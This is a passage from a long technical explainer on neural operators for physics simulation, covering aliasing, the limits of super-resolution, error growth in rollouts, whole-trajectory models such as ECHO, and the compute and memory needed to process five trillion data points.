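The researchers also tried the simplest conversion, which resizes every input to 128 × 128, runs the U-Net and resizes the output. Its error was steady across grids, but resizing limited its accuracy by discarding any detail too fine for the 128 × 128 grid. They acknowledge that a network that can handle any grid is sometimes less accurate on a particular grid than one designed for it.

According to Caltech, the version of this work published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* includes a second problem, fluid flowing through porous material. The neural operators were trained on 128 × 128 grids, or 16,384 points, and remained accurate on grids of 64 × 64 and 256 × 256. Conventional networks generally became less accurate when the resolution changed. These results are encouraging, but doubling the resolution is a modest step. The tests also can't show how well the networks would handle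 a flow with important features too small for the training grid.

### Aliasing

The conversion recipe leaves activation functions unchanged, and they are a major source of error when the grid changes. A grid of N evenly spaced points around a ring can represent only waves with up to about N/2 cycles around the ring. A shorter wave rises and falls between the points, so its recorded values match those of a longer wave, an effect called aliasing. The longer wave's number of cycles is the distance from the shorter wave's number to the nearest multiple of N. On 16 points, a wave with 12 cycles is recorded as one with 4, because 16 − 12 = 4.

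Suppose a layer squares its input, as a simple stand-in for an activation function, and the input is sin 6x. A grid of 16 points can represent this wave without trouble. Its square is

½ − ½ cos 12x

but on 16 points the computer has the values of ½ − ½ cos 4x. Let the next layer apply the heat multipliers from the earlier ring example, exp(−0.1k²). The multiplier for wave 4 is 0.202, so the output is about ½ − 0.10 cos 4x. On a grid of 32 points, wave 12 appears correctly, its multiplier reduces it to less than a millionth of its height, and the output is almost exactly ½ everywhere. The same weights and the same input function have produced answers that differ by as much as a fifth.

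A trained network doesn't necessarily give a better answer on a finer grid. A network trained on 16 points may have learned to correct for the false wave 4, and it would still make that correction on 32 points, where the false wave is absent. In *Spectral Neural Operators*, Fanaskov and Oseledets (2022) found that a Fourier operator's error was larger on a finer grid, which they attribute to aliasing.

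*Representation Equivalent Neural Operators* (Bartolucci, de Bézenac and colleagues, 2023; first titled *Are neural operators really neural operators?*) proposes a strict standard. A computer samples the input, processes the samples and rebuilds a continuous function from the result. Any difference between that function and the ideal operator's output is an aliasing error. A network meets the standard only if the error is zero on every grid that can represent its inputs and outputs. Ordinary convolutional networks and the Fourier neural operator don't meet it.

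Computing the output on a grid twice as fine fixes the problem for squaring, because squaring at most doubles the highest wave number. ReLU is harder to fix because it leaves a sharp corner wherever the input crosses zero, and a sharp corner contains infinitely many waves. No finite grid can represent them all, but the shorter waves are weaker, so a finer grid still reduces the error.

In 2024 Samuel Lanthaler, Andrew Stuart and Margaret Trautner derived a bound on the discretization error of a Fourier neural operator. Subedi and Tewari's survey *Operator Learning* (2025) explains that, for a network with fixed weights, the bound limits the difference between running it on a grid and evaluating it exactly. *Stability and Discretization Error of State Space Model Neural Operators* (2026) analyzes a newer design similarly, adding the error each layer creates to the error it receives from earlier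 layers. The survey argues that the error from training a network on one grid and using it on another matters more in practice. A bound for fixed weights can't show whether training on coarse data produced the right weights.

### Detail the model has no weights for

A Fourier layer that keeps 16 waves has no multipliers for wave 17 and above, and running it on a finer grid doesn't add any. This did no harm in the heat example, where the short waves fade almost completely, but it matters much more when short waves survive. Suppose a current carries the pattern sin 20x around the ring by a quarter of a wavelength, which turns it into −cos 20x. The Fourier part of the layer discards wave 20. The part that bypasses the Fourier transform can make the pattern taller or shorter, but can't slide it sideways. The multiple of sin 20x closest to −cos 20x is zero, so the best that one such layer can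 do without an activation function is output zero, an error of 100 percent.

Keeping more waves helps only if the training data contains them, and data on a 64-point grid contains nothing about wave 50. Fanaskov and Oseledets trained networks on 100 points and tested them on 300, using inputs with shorter waves than the training data had. The error rose sharply as the waves got shorter.

### Between the grid points

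Zero-shot super-resolution means training a model on coarse outputs and using it to predict on a finer grid without more training. Anandkumar told Caltech that neural operators avoid approximations that could be "wrong on the points in between the grid". In *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, Subedi and Tewari (2026) prove that no method can guarantee accuracy between grid points without further assumptions.

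Their proof uses a simple operator that computes one number from the input function, then gives each output point either that number or its negative. The signs are random from point to point but the same for every input. A single training example reveals all the signs on the training grid, so a method can predict perfectly there. It has no information about the signs at the points in between, however much data it gets on that grid. Subedi and Tewari trained a Fourier operator on 2,056 examples of this problem at 128 points. Its error was 0.7 percent at 128 points, 96 percent at 256 and 123 percent at 512.

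Temperatures and pressures don't usually jump at random between neighboring points, and the same paper shows that smoothness makes super-resolution possible. If the true and predicted outputs are both smooth enough, then on uniform grids

error on the fine grid ≤ 2 × error on the training grid + C / N²ᵅ

These are average squared errors, and N is the number of training points in each direction. The exponent α is between 0 and 1 and measures smoothness, with α = 1 for a function whose slope is bounded. In that case, doubling the training resolution cuts the last term to a quarter. The formula doesn't include the resolution of the fine grid, so the guarantee is the same whether the trained model later runs on twice as many points or a hundred times as many. The constant C grows with the square of the steepest change in the output. A narrow hot spot in a chip can be smooth but still steep enough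 to make the guarantee useless on a coarse training grid.

Shock waves break the smoothness condition because the solution jumps. Subedi and Tewari tested this on Burgers' equation without viscosity, which forms shocks even from a smooth start. A Fourier operator trained on 640 examples at 128 points had an error of 5.8 percent on that grid, 16.1 percent at 256 points and 20.5 percent at 512. The errors were concentrated near the shocks.

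Berner and colleagues give a more optimistic bound, in which the error on a new grid is at most the sum of the approximation error, the training error and the discretization errors of the two grids. The two results are compatible because the training error in their bound covers the whole continuous function, including between grid points, and coarse data can't show whether that error is small.

### Separating grid spacing from fine detail

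A finer grid usually adds both more points and more visible detail. In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (2025), Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Darcy flow, Burgers' equation and turbulent Navier–Stokes flow.

In one experiment, the researchers removed all waves with wavenumbers above 8 from the Darcy data, then sampled it on grids with 16, 32, 64 and 128 points per side. Every grid contained the same information, but Fourier operators trained on one grid still made larger errors on the others. Their predictions also contained waves with wavenumbers above 8, which were in neither the training nor the test data. In another experiment, the grid stayed at 128 points per side while the amount of detail changed. The error grew as the test data became less like the training data, including when the test data had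 less detail. This matters for anyone who hopes to train a model on fine grids and run it on coarse ones for early designs.

When both changes happened together, the losses varied across test resolutions by a factor of 1 for Darcy flow, 2 for Burgers' equation and 10 for Navier–Stokes. Even on Darcy flow, a network trained at 16 points per side produced visible stripes when run at 128. In the Navier–Stokes predictions, false fine detail built up from one time step to the next.

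These findings seem to contradict the steady errors that Berner and colleagues reported for the Fourier operator. The two groups used different flows. The most likely explanation is that the Nvidia and Caltech flow had little important detail finer than its training grid, while the turbulent flow had a lot. If so, whether a model can change resolution depends at least as much on the physical problem as on the architecture. That would also make the company's reported jump from one trillion data points in training to five trillion in use hard to interpret without knowing whether the extra points made the grid finer or covered a larger region.

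### Remedies

Sakarvadia and colleagues tested several proposed fixes, including a physics loss, which is a training penalty for violating the governing equation. In principle, the penalty applies even at scales missing from the data. They gave it 10, 25 or 50 percent of the weight in training, and each time the network did worse than one trained on data alone, though 10 percent did the least harm. The researchers suggest that the penalty makes training harder, so a better training method might change this result.

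Two other designs limit the range of waves a network handles. The convolutional neural operator works at one fixed resolution and resizes its inputs and outputs. CROP converts every input to a fixed internal grid and converts the result back. In tests, the convolutional neural operator avoided aliasing and matched the long waves well, but it couldn't predict waves shorter than those in its training data. CROP also struggled with the short waves. On the Navier–Stokes data, where long waves hold most of the energy, both designs had lower average errors than the plain Fourier operator, so they may suit an engineer who doesn't need the finest detail.

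The most successful remedy was to train on several resolutions. Mixing two resolutions helped mainly at those two, while mixing all four gave good results at all four. Most of the examples could be coarse, and coarse solver runs take much less computation. Mostly coarse datasets were 96 to 98 percent smaller than those using only the finest grid. Training time fell from 21.9 hours to 9.6 for Navier–Stokes but barely changed for Burgers' equation, from 6.0 hours to 5.8.

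A model trained on mixed resolutions no longer makes zero-shot predictions on fine grids, because its training included fine data. Berner and colleagues maintain that neural operators can give consistent predictions without mixed-resolution training, but they agree that a few fine examples can reduce discretization errors. They also say that at least some of the training data must be fine enough to resolve the physics. An engineer who wants dependable answers on a fine grid therefore still needs some fine solver runs, both to train the model and to check its predictions.

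## Predicting a whole stretch of space and time at once

The five trillion data points in the company's test cover time as well as space. According to Summify, the model processes this data without compression. The inclusion of time suggests that the model uses whole-trajectory prediction, treating time as one more axis and predicting every moment of a period in one pass, though neither Summify nor Dastin states this outright. The usual alternative is a rollout, where a model predicts a short step ahead and then uses that prediction as its next input.

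### Rollouts and how their errors grow

Rollouts are popular because they are easier to train. As *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) points out, a one-step model only has to learn how one snapshot leads to the next, and each solver run supplies many examples. A run with 101 snapshots gives 100 training pairs for a one-step model but only one example for a model that predicts the whole run. A rollout can also continue for as long as the user likes.

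The weakness comes from a difference between training and use. *A Constitutive Markov Physics-Informed Neural Operator (MPNO) for Autoregressive Stability* (2026) explains that training usually supplies the true snapshot at every step. In use, only the first snapshot is true, and every later input contains the model's own errors. Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

A simple formula shows how much it can matter. Let each step add a new error ε and multiply the existing error by 1 + a. The error is ε after one step and ε(1 + a) + ε after two. After n steps it is

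ε + ε(1 + a) + … + ε(1 + a)ⁿ⁻¹ = ε((1 + a)ⁿ − 1)/a

With ε = 0.1 percent and a = 0.05, the error is about 21 percent after 50 steps and 261 percent after 100. Real errors usually level off before then because most physical quantities are bounded, but the prediction is still useless.

The result depends heavily on a. If a is zero, the same model's error is only 5 percent after 50 steps and 10 percent after 100. For a rod with both ends in ice water, a can be negative, because all temperature differences fade. With a = −0.05, the error never exceeds 2 percent.

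Two papers derive more general versions of the formula as upper limits on the error. In *Flow marching for a generative PDE foundation model* (2025), the growth factor measures how much the true physics amplifies small differences, and ε is the network's error on its own imperfect snapshots. In *Autoregression-Free Neural Operators for Time-Dependent PDEs* (2026), the growth factor measures how much the network amplifies them, and ε is its error on true snapshots. The second version means that a network that amplifies small differences can drift even when the real system would damp them, and a one-step test on true snapshots would not reveal this.

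Some rollouts stay accurate over short periods. *Fast Surrogate Modeling of Excitable and Oscillatory FitzHugh-Nagumo Dynamics* (2026) tests a Fourier operator on a simplified model of nerve pulses. After 50 steps, which covered only half a unit of time, the errors in the model's two quantities were about 0.5 and 0.7 percent. The paper warns that the error could become a concern over longer periods.

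*HERO* (2026) reports 200-step rollouts in which a plain Fourier operator's error grew rapidly. By step 100, its waves were visibly out of place and had the wrong heights. To counter this, the paper's method compares the network during training with earlier saved versions of itself as well as with the true solution. This slowed the error's growth but didn't stop it.

### The rollout-reliability benchmark

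In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Park, Koric and colleagues (2026) measured how often short-term accuracy survives a long rollout. They trained a Fourier operator and a DeepONet from scratch and fine-tuned four larger models that other groups had pretrained on many kinds of physics. They trained each of these six models on six two-dimensional problems with four training-set sizes per problem, from a single solver run up to 32 or 64, which gave 144 trained networks. The main counts exclude a seventh model, which they tested without fine-tuning, and a seventh problem, whose runs were too short for the comparison.

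For each network, the researchers compared the average error over snapshots 10 to 20 with the average over the full run, which ended at snapshot 100 for five problems and 55 for the sixth. Their main score is the error divided by how much the quantity varies across space. A score of 1 is about as bad as predicting the average value everywhere.

The score was worse over the full run than over the short window in 140 of 144 cases, and the median increase was 2.04-fold. Over the short window, 104 networks scored below 1, but only 53 did over the full run. No short-window score exceeded 10, but twelve full-run scores did, and the worst was about a trillion. With the largest training sets, the score worsened in every case, and the median increase was 2.91-fold. The table shows the model with the lowest full-run error on each problem at that training size.

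| Problem | Best model over the full run | Short-window score | Full-run score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid interacting with a structure | Walrus | 0.109 | 0.740 |
| Flow past a cylinder | Fourier operator | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| Flow past a controlled cylinder | DPOT | 0.068 | 0.616 |
| Flow past an airfoil | DPOT | 0.251 | 0.687 |
| Reacting and diffusing chemicals | DPOT | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| Incompressible Navier–Stokes flow | Walrus | 0.148 | 0.550 |

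Pretraining usually helped. Over the full run, at least one pretrained model beat both models trained from scratch in 21 of the 24 combinations of problem and training size. But even the best model was often too inaccurate to replace a solver. How much the error grew also depended heavily on the physical problem. It hardly grew for reacting chemicals but rose ninefold for the controlled cylinder.

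How researchers choose which version of a network to keep might explain part of the growth. In five of the six training procedures, they kept the version with the best one-step accuracy. For Walrus, they kept the version that did best in multi-step rollouts, yet its median increase was 2.70-fold.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for a model with much more training data. Even the largest training sets were small, and four of the six problems tested the networks on flows that were faster or slower, relative to their viscosity, than those in training. Park and colleagues also ran every model as a rollout, so the benchmark can't show whether predicting the whole trajectory at once would have worked better.

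### Making time another axis

To predict a whole trajectory, a neural operator can use the same kernel layer as before, with time added:

v_next(x, t) = σ( W v(x, t) + ∫∫ κ(x, t, y, s) v(y, s) dy ds )

The layer now combines values from every position y and every moment s, which avoids feeding errors back into the model. On the heated ring, for example, the height of wave k at time t is its starting height times exp(−0.1k²t), so wave 3 shrinks from 0.5 to 0.319 at time 0.5 and to 0.203 at time 1. A one-pass model can learn a separate multiplier for each moment. If its multiplier for time 0.5 is wrong, the prediction for time 1 is unaffected, because the model computes it from the starting profile.

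Predictions for late times can still be poor, because it may be hard to learn how a starting state relates to a much later one. In the 2020 Navier–Stokes tests of the Fourier operator, the one-pass version was more accurate than the rollout at the highest viscosity but less accurate at the two lower ones when both were trained on 1,000 runs.

Whole-trajectory prediction also needs far more memory, because the computer must hold every moment at once. For 1,000 snapshots of a billion values each, it must hold a trillion values, while a rollout can work on a billion at a time. The length of the period is also usually fixed in advance, so a model trained on one-minute periods has no output for the second minute. An engineer can use the end of the first prediction as the start of another, but this is a rollout with fewer, longer steps.

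Predicting the whole stretch at once can also violate cause and effect. *Time-Invariant Neural Operators with Applications in Solving Time-Dependent PDEs* (2026) calls an operator time-causal if its output at any moment never depends on future information. If two runs use the same rod, but a heater switches on after 40 seconds in one and stays off in the other, the predicted temperatures for the first 40 seconds should be identical. A rollout guarantees this if each step uses only the heater settings up to that moment. A Fourier layer that covers time doesn't, because each of its waves spans the whole minute. Switching on the heater changes the heights of those waves and can alter the predicted temperature at 20 seconds. If the only input is the starting state, no later information can leak backward, but the predictions for different moments can still be inconsistent with one another.

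A related problem can arise in training. The model in *Physics-Informed Laplace Neural Operator for Solving Partial Differential Equations* (2026) predicts the whole period in one pass, and its training penalizes violations of the governing equation. Without a correction, training can reduce violations late in the period while the early predictions are still wrong, so the late predictions follow the equation from an incorrect state. The paper corrects this by giving early moments more weight.

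Summify lists causality among the principles that the company's model can learn from different areas of physics. If that is accurate, the model's predictions may usually keep events in the right order, but this isn't guaranteed.

### ECHO

ECHO is a whole-trajectory model that saves memory through compression. Kassaï Koupaï, Le Boudec and Gallinari (2025) describe its three-part process in *Efficient Generative Transformer Operators for Million-Point PDEs*.

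1. An encoder transfers the data from any mesh to a regular grid, then shrinks it in stages in both space and time.
2. A Transformer keeps the compressed version of the known moments and fills the unknown ones with random noise. It then turns the noise into a plausible trajectory over several rounds, working on all moments together.
3. A decoder expands the result back to the original quantities at any requested positions.

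In one fluid-flow test, the encoder reduced ten snapshots of a 512 × 512 grid, about 2.6 million values, to 2,880 tokens of 32 numbers each. Attention over these tokens involves about eight million pairs, compared with roughly seven trillion for the raw values. Because ECHO fills in whichever moments are missing, the same trained model can also reconstruct the beginning of a trajectory from its end.

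On four two-dimensional systems, ECHO had the lowest error for forward prediction, but its lead over the best rollout model was modest. For example, its error was 9.3 percent against 9.9 percent on a fluid heated from below, and 28.7 percent against 33.3 percent on a fluid full of self-propelled particles. A second version of ECHO, which gives one fixed answer without starting from noise, did worse than a rollout Transformer called AViT on three of the four systems. So predicting in one pass doesn't by itself explain ECHO's lead, although compression may have put both versions at a disadvantage.

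The difference was clearer in three dimensions. On a turbulent magnetized fluid, a Fourier operator predicted the first snapshot best, with an error of 17 percent compared with ECHO's 27 percent, but its rollout soon diverged. ECHO was more stable, with an average error of 55 percent over 16 snapshots, compared with 67 percent for the best rollout that didn't diverge. An error of 55 percent is still too large for most engineering uses.

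Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues compared models' memory limits on a two-dimensional flow with a 1,024 × 1,024 grid and over 20 million values across all snapshots. Five competing models ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor. ECHO finished with an error of 39 percent. The grid was twice as fine in each direction as any ECHO had trained on. The company's reported five trillion data points are about 250,000 times the number of values in this test.

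To predict beyond its training period, ECHO generates one segment after another, so the prediction becomes partly a rollout. On a model of shallow water flowing around a sphere, the error grew from 1.2 percent at 40 steps, the length of its training trajectories, to 3.2 percent at 160. In a turbulent flow, the large swirls kept about the right energy over long predictions, but the small ones did not. The researchers attribute the loss of fine detail partly to compression. If the company's model really works on uncompressed data, it would avoid that source of error but would need much more memory.

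### The limit set by chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they affect the whole system. For example, suppose a rule moves a point around a ring of length 1 by doubling its distance from a fixed mark at each step and dropping any complete laps. A point at 0.3 moves to 0.6 and then to 0.2. Two points that start 0.001 apart are 0.002 apart after one step, and after ten steps the difference has grown to 1.024, more than a full lap. A measurement accurate to 0.001 therefore gives no useful information about where the point will be after ten steps. Making the measurement a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

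A rollout would apply the doubling rule ten times, while a one-pass model would multiply the starting position by 1,024 and drop the complete laps. Both calculations are exact, and both turn an initial uncertainty of 0.001 into a full lap. Predicting the whole trajectory at once can avoid errors that a rollout adds along the way, but it can't remove errors in the starting measurement.

Other features remain predictable. Over a long run, the point spends a quarter of its time in each quarter of the ring, from almost any starting position. Similarly, a model can predict the average drag on a truck or how often gusts exceed a certain speed without predicting each swirl of air.

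Forecasters also use ensembles, which are sets of predictions from slightly different starting states. If 1,000 points start within 0.001 of one another on the ring, they cover about 3 percent of it after five steps and all of it after ten. Forecasters use the spread to judge how long they can trust the forecast. A fast surrogate makes large ensembles practical, and Anandkumar (2024) gives this as an advantage of neural operators in weather forecasting. Latent Space reports that the weather model FourCastNet 3 stays stable in rollouts lasting months, but a stable rollout can produce realistic weather and still be wrong about a particular day.

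Training a model to produce a single best answer also works poorly for chaotic systems once their exact state is unpredictable. The answer with the lowest average squared error is then the average of all the possible outcomes, which for turbulent flow is unrealistically smooth. ECHO can instead generate several trajectories from the same input by starting with different noise. Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues generated 16 for each test case and compared their spread with the actual error of their average. A spread-to-error ratio of 1 means the spread correctly reflects the error. ECHO's ratios for forward prediction were between 0.67 and 0.93, so it was somewhat overconfident, while a competing generative model scored between 0.12 and 0.59.

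Chaos affects some of the company's intended uses much more than others. Heat conduction in a solid chip smooths out small differences, so an accurate model could predict the temperature far ahead, given the chip's future power use. If a fan blows turbulent air over the chip, the exact airflow soon becomes unpredictable, but an engineer may need only the average cooling.

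## What five trillion data points means and what it takes to process them

A grid with 1,500 points along each of three spatial dimensions, recorded at 1,500 moments, holds 5.06 trillion values. The same total allows a finer grid at fewer moments, or several quantities at each point, such as a fluid's density, pressure and three components of velocity. Each layout below holds about five trillion data points.

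| Points per side | Moments | Quantities | Spacing in a one-metre cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 1 mm |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 1 | 0.67 mm |
| 2,048 | 582 | 1 | 0.49 mm |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 mm |

Five trillion data points is still coarse for some of the company's intended uses. Features on a modern chip are tens of nanometres wide. At a spacing of 50 nanometres, a layer one centimetre square and ten micrometres thick has 200,000 × 200,000 × 200 points, or eight trillion, for one quantity at one moment. An engineer would therefore have to simulate a small part of the chip or average over many transistors. A one-kilometre grid of the atmosphere with 100 levels has about 51 billion points, so five trillion data points would cover five quantities at about 20 moments.

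In four dimensions, a small gain in resolution adds a lot of data points. Summify reports a jump from one trillion points in training to five trillion at inference, which requires going from 1,000 to only about 1,500 points in each dimension.

The five trillion data points may also include the model's output, since Dastin describes the model as able to "take in and produce" vast amounts of information. If the input were only the first snapshot of the grid, with 1,500 points per side, it would have 3.4 billion values, and the model would produce the other 99.9 percent of the data.

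### Data points and tokens

To illustrate the five-million-to-one ratio with flagship language models, Dastin's story compares the test to reading *War and Peace* five million times in one sitting. The count is about right, because the novel has nearly 600,000 words in English, or somewhat under a million tokens.

A data point usually adds much less information than a token, though the two take up similar space on a disk. A token is one choice from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, which takes about 17 bits to record, and a data point stored in two bytes takes 16. The data point usually adds less because it is so similar to its neighbors. On the heated ring, the profile sin x + 0.5 sin 3x contains two waves, and two numbers describe it completely whether an engineer samples it at 64 points or a trillion. A grid, unlike a text, can also be sampled more finely. Making it ten times finer in each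 of four dimensions multiplies the data points by 10,000, but adds no new information if the coarser grid already captured the physics.

Film is a closer comparison. A frame of 4K video has 3,840 × 2,160 pixels with three color values each, or about 25 million values. At 24 frames per second, five trillion values make about 2.3 hours of uncompressed video, so the company's test input was about the size of one feature film. At one byte per value, that film would take up five terabytes, which a streaming service might compress to about 20 gigabytes because neighboring pixels and successive frames are so alike. A grid that only just resolves a turbulent flow has less repetition than a film, so the test could have contained a great deal of real detail, but we can't tell from the count alone.

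### Memory

At two bytes per value, five trillion values take up 10 terabytes, so one input to the company's model could be two-thirds the size of The Well, the open collection of physics simulations used to train the Walrus model. The Well holds 15 terabytes across 19 scenarios, according to the Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* (2025).

Accelerators, the processors that run large AI models, have far less memory than the input requires. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so just storing the input would take 35 of them. A server, or node, with eight of them has 2.3 terabytes, which fits Summify's account that the company's samples are too large for a whole node.

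A neural operator also expands each value into many channels. With 64 channels, the data inside one layer takes 640 terabytes. That would fill the memory of about 2,200 accelerators, leaving no room for the weights or the layer's output.

Training requires more memory per data point than inference. At inference, a computer can discard a layer's input once it has computed the output. In training, it normally keeps the values from every layer because it needs them to calculate how to adjust the weights. For one trillion data points, 64 channels and four layers, those values take 512 terabytes, not much less than the 640 terabytes needed for a single layer at five trillion data points. That may be why the company's training context is smaller than its inference context.

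Actual programs use more memory than these minimums. *Model-Parallel Fourier Neural Operators as Learned Surrogates for Large-Scale Parametric PDEs* (Grady, Khan and colleagues, 2022) describes a Fourier operator trained to predict how carbon dioxide spreads underground. Each example's output had 60 × 60 × 64 points at 30 moments, or 6.9 million values. Even training on one example at a time needed more memory than a 16-gigabyte graphics processor had, which works out to more than 2,300 bytes per value. Some of that memory held the weights, which don't grow with the grid.

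### Fourier transforms and attention

The usual operation count for a fast Fourier transform of n values is 5n log₂ n. For five trillion values, that is about 10¹⁵ operations per channel. A network with 64 channels and four Fourier layers, each with a forward and an inverse transform, needs about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations for its transforms. If 2,500 accelerators each sustained ten trillion operations per second, well below their peak, the transforms would take about 20 seconds.

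Plain attention over the same values involves 2.5 × 10²⁵ pairs. With 64 channels, scoring each pair and adding its contribution takes about 256 operations, so four layers need 2.6 × 10²⁸, roughly 50 billion times as many as the Fourier transforms need.

Anandkumar told Latent Space that all the world's compute would not be enough for a Transformer at this scale, a claim that these numbers can roughly test. Suppose the world's AI accelerators together sustain 10²² operations per second, or ten million chips running at 10¹⁵ each. Four layers of attention over a trillion points would then take a little over a day, and over five trillion points about a month. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per example as inference, so one training pass through a thousand examples of a trillion points would take about ten years. The claim is therefore fair for training, although taken literally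 it is an exaggeration for a single prediction.

Her estimate of the context length, at least hundreds of billions, also seems high. She said that industrial problems start at "a few hundred grid points" per dimension. A grid with 300 points in each of four dimensions has 8.1 billion points. Reaching 100 billion takes about 560 per dimension, or fewer if the count includes several quantities at each point. At 8.1 billion points, 2,500 accelerators running at 10¹⁵ operations per second could finish four layers of plain attention in seven or eight hours. This is too slow to be useful, but it would use far less than all the world's compute.

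The main objection to her argument is that Transformers for physics rarely compare raw data points. If each token covers a patch 16 points wide in each of four dimensions, it represents 65,536 values. Five trillion values then become 76 million tokens, and the number of pairs to compare falls by a factor of about four billion. ECHO compressed about 900 values into each token. At that ratio, five trillion values become 5.5 billion tokens, and the same 2,500 accelerators could compute one attention layer in about 50 minutes.

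Transolver, another Transformer for physics, assigns mesh points to a small number of learned groups and computes attention between the groups. *Scaling Path for Neural Simulators*, a slide deck by the model's developers, reports that Transolver runs faster on large meshes than Transformers with simplified attention, whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of points. The developers tested Transolver on six standard benchmarks and on car and airfoil designs.

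Grouping or compressing points risks losing fine detail. The company's model avoids that risk if it processes raw data, as Summify says, but a Fourier layer also compresses data. If the layer keeps 100 waves per direction on the 1,500-point grid, it retains about one in 3,200 of the transform's numbers. The rest of the detail reaches the next layer only through the pointwise term W v(x). If the company uses such layers, its model could take in five trillion uncompressed values and still combine distant parts of the input only at a coarse scale.

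### Splitting one input across many processors

Developers usually speed up training by giving each processor a complete copy of the network and a different set of examples. Each example must then fit in one processor's memory, which Grady and colleagues found limits Fourier operators to small problems. For three-dimensional data that changes in time, processors available in 2022 ran out of memory beyond about 64 points per side. Another common method puts different layers on different processors, but each processor must still hold all the data for its layer. An input too large for one processor must therefore be split across several.

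The simplest way to split the grid among accelerators is to cut it along one direction into slabs. A grid with 1,500 points per side allows at most 1,500 slabs, but 64 channels require at least 2,200 accelerators. Cutting along two directions produces more pieces, which are long, thin blocks called pencils. For example, 2,500 accelerators in a 50 × 50 arrangement could each hold a pencil 30 points wide, 30 points deep and 1,500 points long, at all 1,500 moments. With 64 channels, each pencil would fill 259 of its accelerator's 288 gigabytes.

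Each processor can then apply the activation function and the matrix W to its own points without exchanging grid data, but all the processors must use the same W. When Grady and colleagues let each processor train its own copy, the predictions had visible seams where the pieces met.

When an operation uses neighboring points, processors have to exchange the values at the edges of their sections. Suppose four processors share a rod with 100 points, and the second has points 26 to 50. The simple heat rule updates each point using the points next to it, so the second processor needs only the temperatures at points 25 and 51 from its neighbors to update all 25 of its own points. The exchange remains small in three dimensions. A cube with 100 points per side has a million points and needs about 60,000 values from its neighbors, or 6 percent of its own total. With 200 points per side, the share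 falls to 3 percent.

A Fourier transform needs much more communication because every wave depends on every point. A computer can transform one direction at a time, but it needs complete lines of data in that direction. Suppose four processors share a 4 × 4 grid, with one row each. Each can transform its own row without communicating. To transform the columns, the first processor must collect the first entry of every row, the second processor the second entry, and so on. This is called an all-to-all exchange, because every processor sends data to every other. Afterwards each processor has one column, and 12 of the 16 numbers have moved. With thousands of processors, nearly all the data moves.

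Grady and colleagues built a Fourier operator that works this way. Their largest test had 512 × 512 × 512 points at 20 moments, or about 2.7 billion values, on up to 512 Nvidia A100 processors with 40 gigabytes of memory each. Five trillion is about 1,900 times as many.

The exchanges soon take longer than the calculations. In *DRIFT*, Taghipour Anvari and Kaeli (2026) count four all-to-all exchanges per Fourier layer in this design. For the company's five trillion data points, with 64 channels and four layers, these exchanges would move about 10 petabytes in total, or 4.1 terabytes for each of 2,500 accelerators. At 100 gigabytes per second per accelerator, the transfers would take at least 41 seconds, twice the estimate for the transforms. Taghipour Anvari and Kaeli measured a larger imbalance on a much smaller grid of 128 × 128 × 64 points, where communication took over 97 percent of the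 network's running time on 4 to 32 older processors.

### Sending less data

Most of that communication is unnecessary, because the Fourier layer discards nearly all the waves right after the transform. DRIFT computes only the waves that the layer will keep. To find the height of a wave, a computer multiplies the value at each point by the wave's value there, then adds the results. Each processor does this for its own points, and the processors then combine their partial sums. Next, each processor multiplies its share of the waves by its share of the weights. Finally, the processors gather the multiplied waves, and each rebuilds the values at its own points.

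In a test on compressible fluid flow, DRIFT produced output identical to the standard method's. On a grid with 128 points per side, DRIFT cut the time for one pass from 9.4 seconds to 0.15 on four processors, and from 1.6 seconds to 0.04 on 32. Communication took about 3 percent of DRIFT's time on four processors but nearly half on 32, so adding processors helped less and less.

The amount of data DRIFT sends depends on the number of waves, not the number of grid points, so DRIFT is ideal for a very fine grid with few waves. For four-dimensional data with 64 channels, 16 waves per direction take up about half a gigabyte, while 100 take up about 800 gigabytes. Every processor has to hold all the waves, so 100 per direction would not fit in 288 gigabytes of memory. A model that needs to keep a lot of fine detail would therefore need a different method.

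Kossaifi, Kovachki, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Grid Tensorized Fourier Neural Operator for High-Resolution PDEs*, avoid exchanges between regions altogether. A point usually depends most on its immediate surroundings, so their method can use a coarser grid farther away. On a two-dimensional grid with 128 points per side, for example, it could work as follows.

1. Divide the grid into 16 regions of 32 × 32 points, and add a margin of 8 points on every side. Each region now has 48 × 48 points.
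2. Take an area twice as wide around the same region, but use only every second point. With the margin, this also gives 48 × 48 points.
3. Take the whole grid, using every fourth point, to get a third set of 48 × 48.
4. Stack the three sets as input channels. The network uses them to predict the 32 × 32 points of the region.
5. Join the 16 predictions. The training penalizes errors in the slopes as well as the values, which helps prevent jumps at the seams.

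Each region involves 2,304 points instead of 16,384, about a seventh as many, so it needs much less memory. The total work increases because the 16 regions together involve 36,864 points. The regions can run on different processors at the same time, or one after another on a single processor.

"Tensorized" means that the method replaces the large table of weights with products of much smaller tables. On a two-dimensional fluid-flow problem, the original Fourier operator had 67 million parameters and an error of 1.34 percent, while a tensorized version had 447,000 parameters and an error of 0.47 percent. Dividing the grid into regions with about half as many points each left the error between 0.42 and 0.49 percent. The paper also reports reducing the number of points sevenfold with lower error than the original Fourier operator.

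Kossaifi and colleagues tested the method only in one and two dimensions. In four dimensions, the savings could be much larger, since the same regions and margins would leave each processor with about a fiftieth of the points. But representing the surroundings coarsely can hide a small distant feature that matters, such as a sharp pressure wave moving toward the region. Summify also describes the input as uncompressed, which conflicts with this method, and doesn't explain how the company's own sharding works.

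### The largest conventional simulations

Five trillion data points is extraordinary for a neural network, but some numerical solvers handle more. *GPU-enabled extreme-scale turbulence simulations* (Yeung, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a pseudo-spectral solver that simulates turbulence on a grid with 32,768 points per side, or 35 trillion in all. It ran on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Oak Ridge's *The new frontier of fluid turbulence simulations* (2026) calls the simulation the largest of three-dimensional turbulence to compute even the small swirls directly instead of approximating them.

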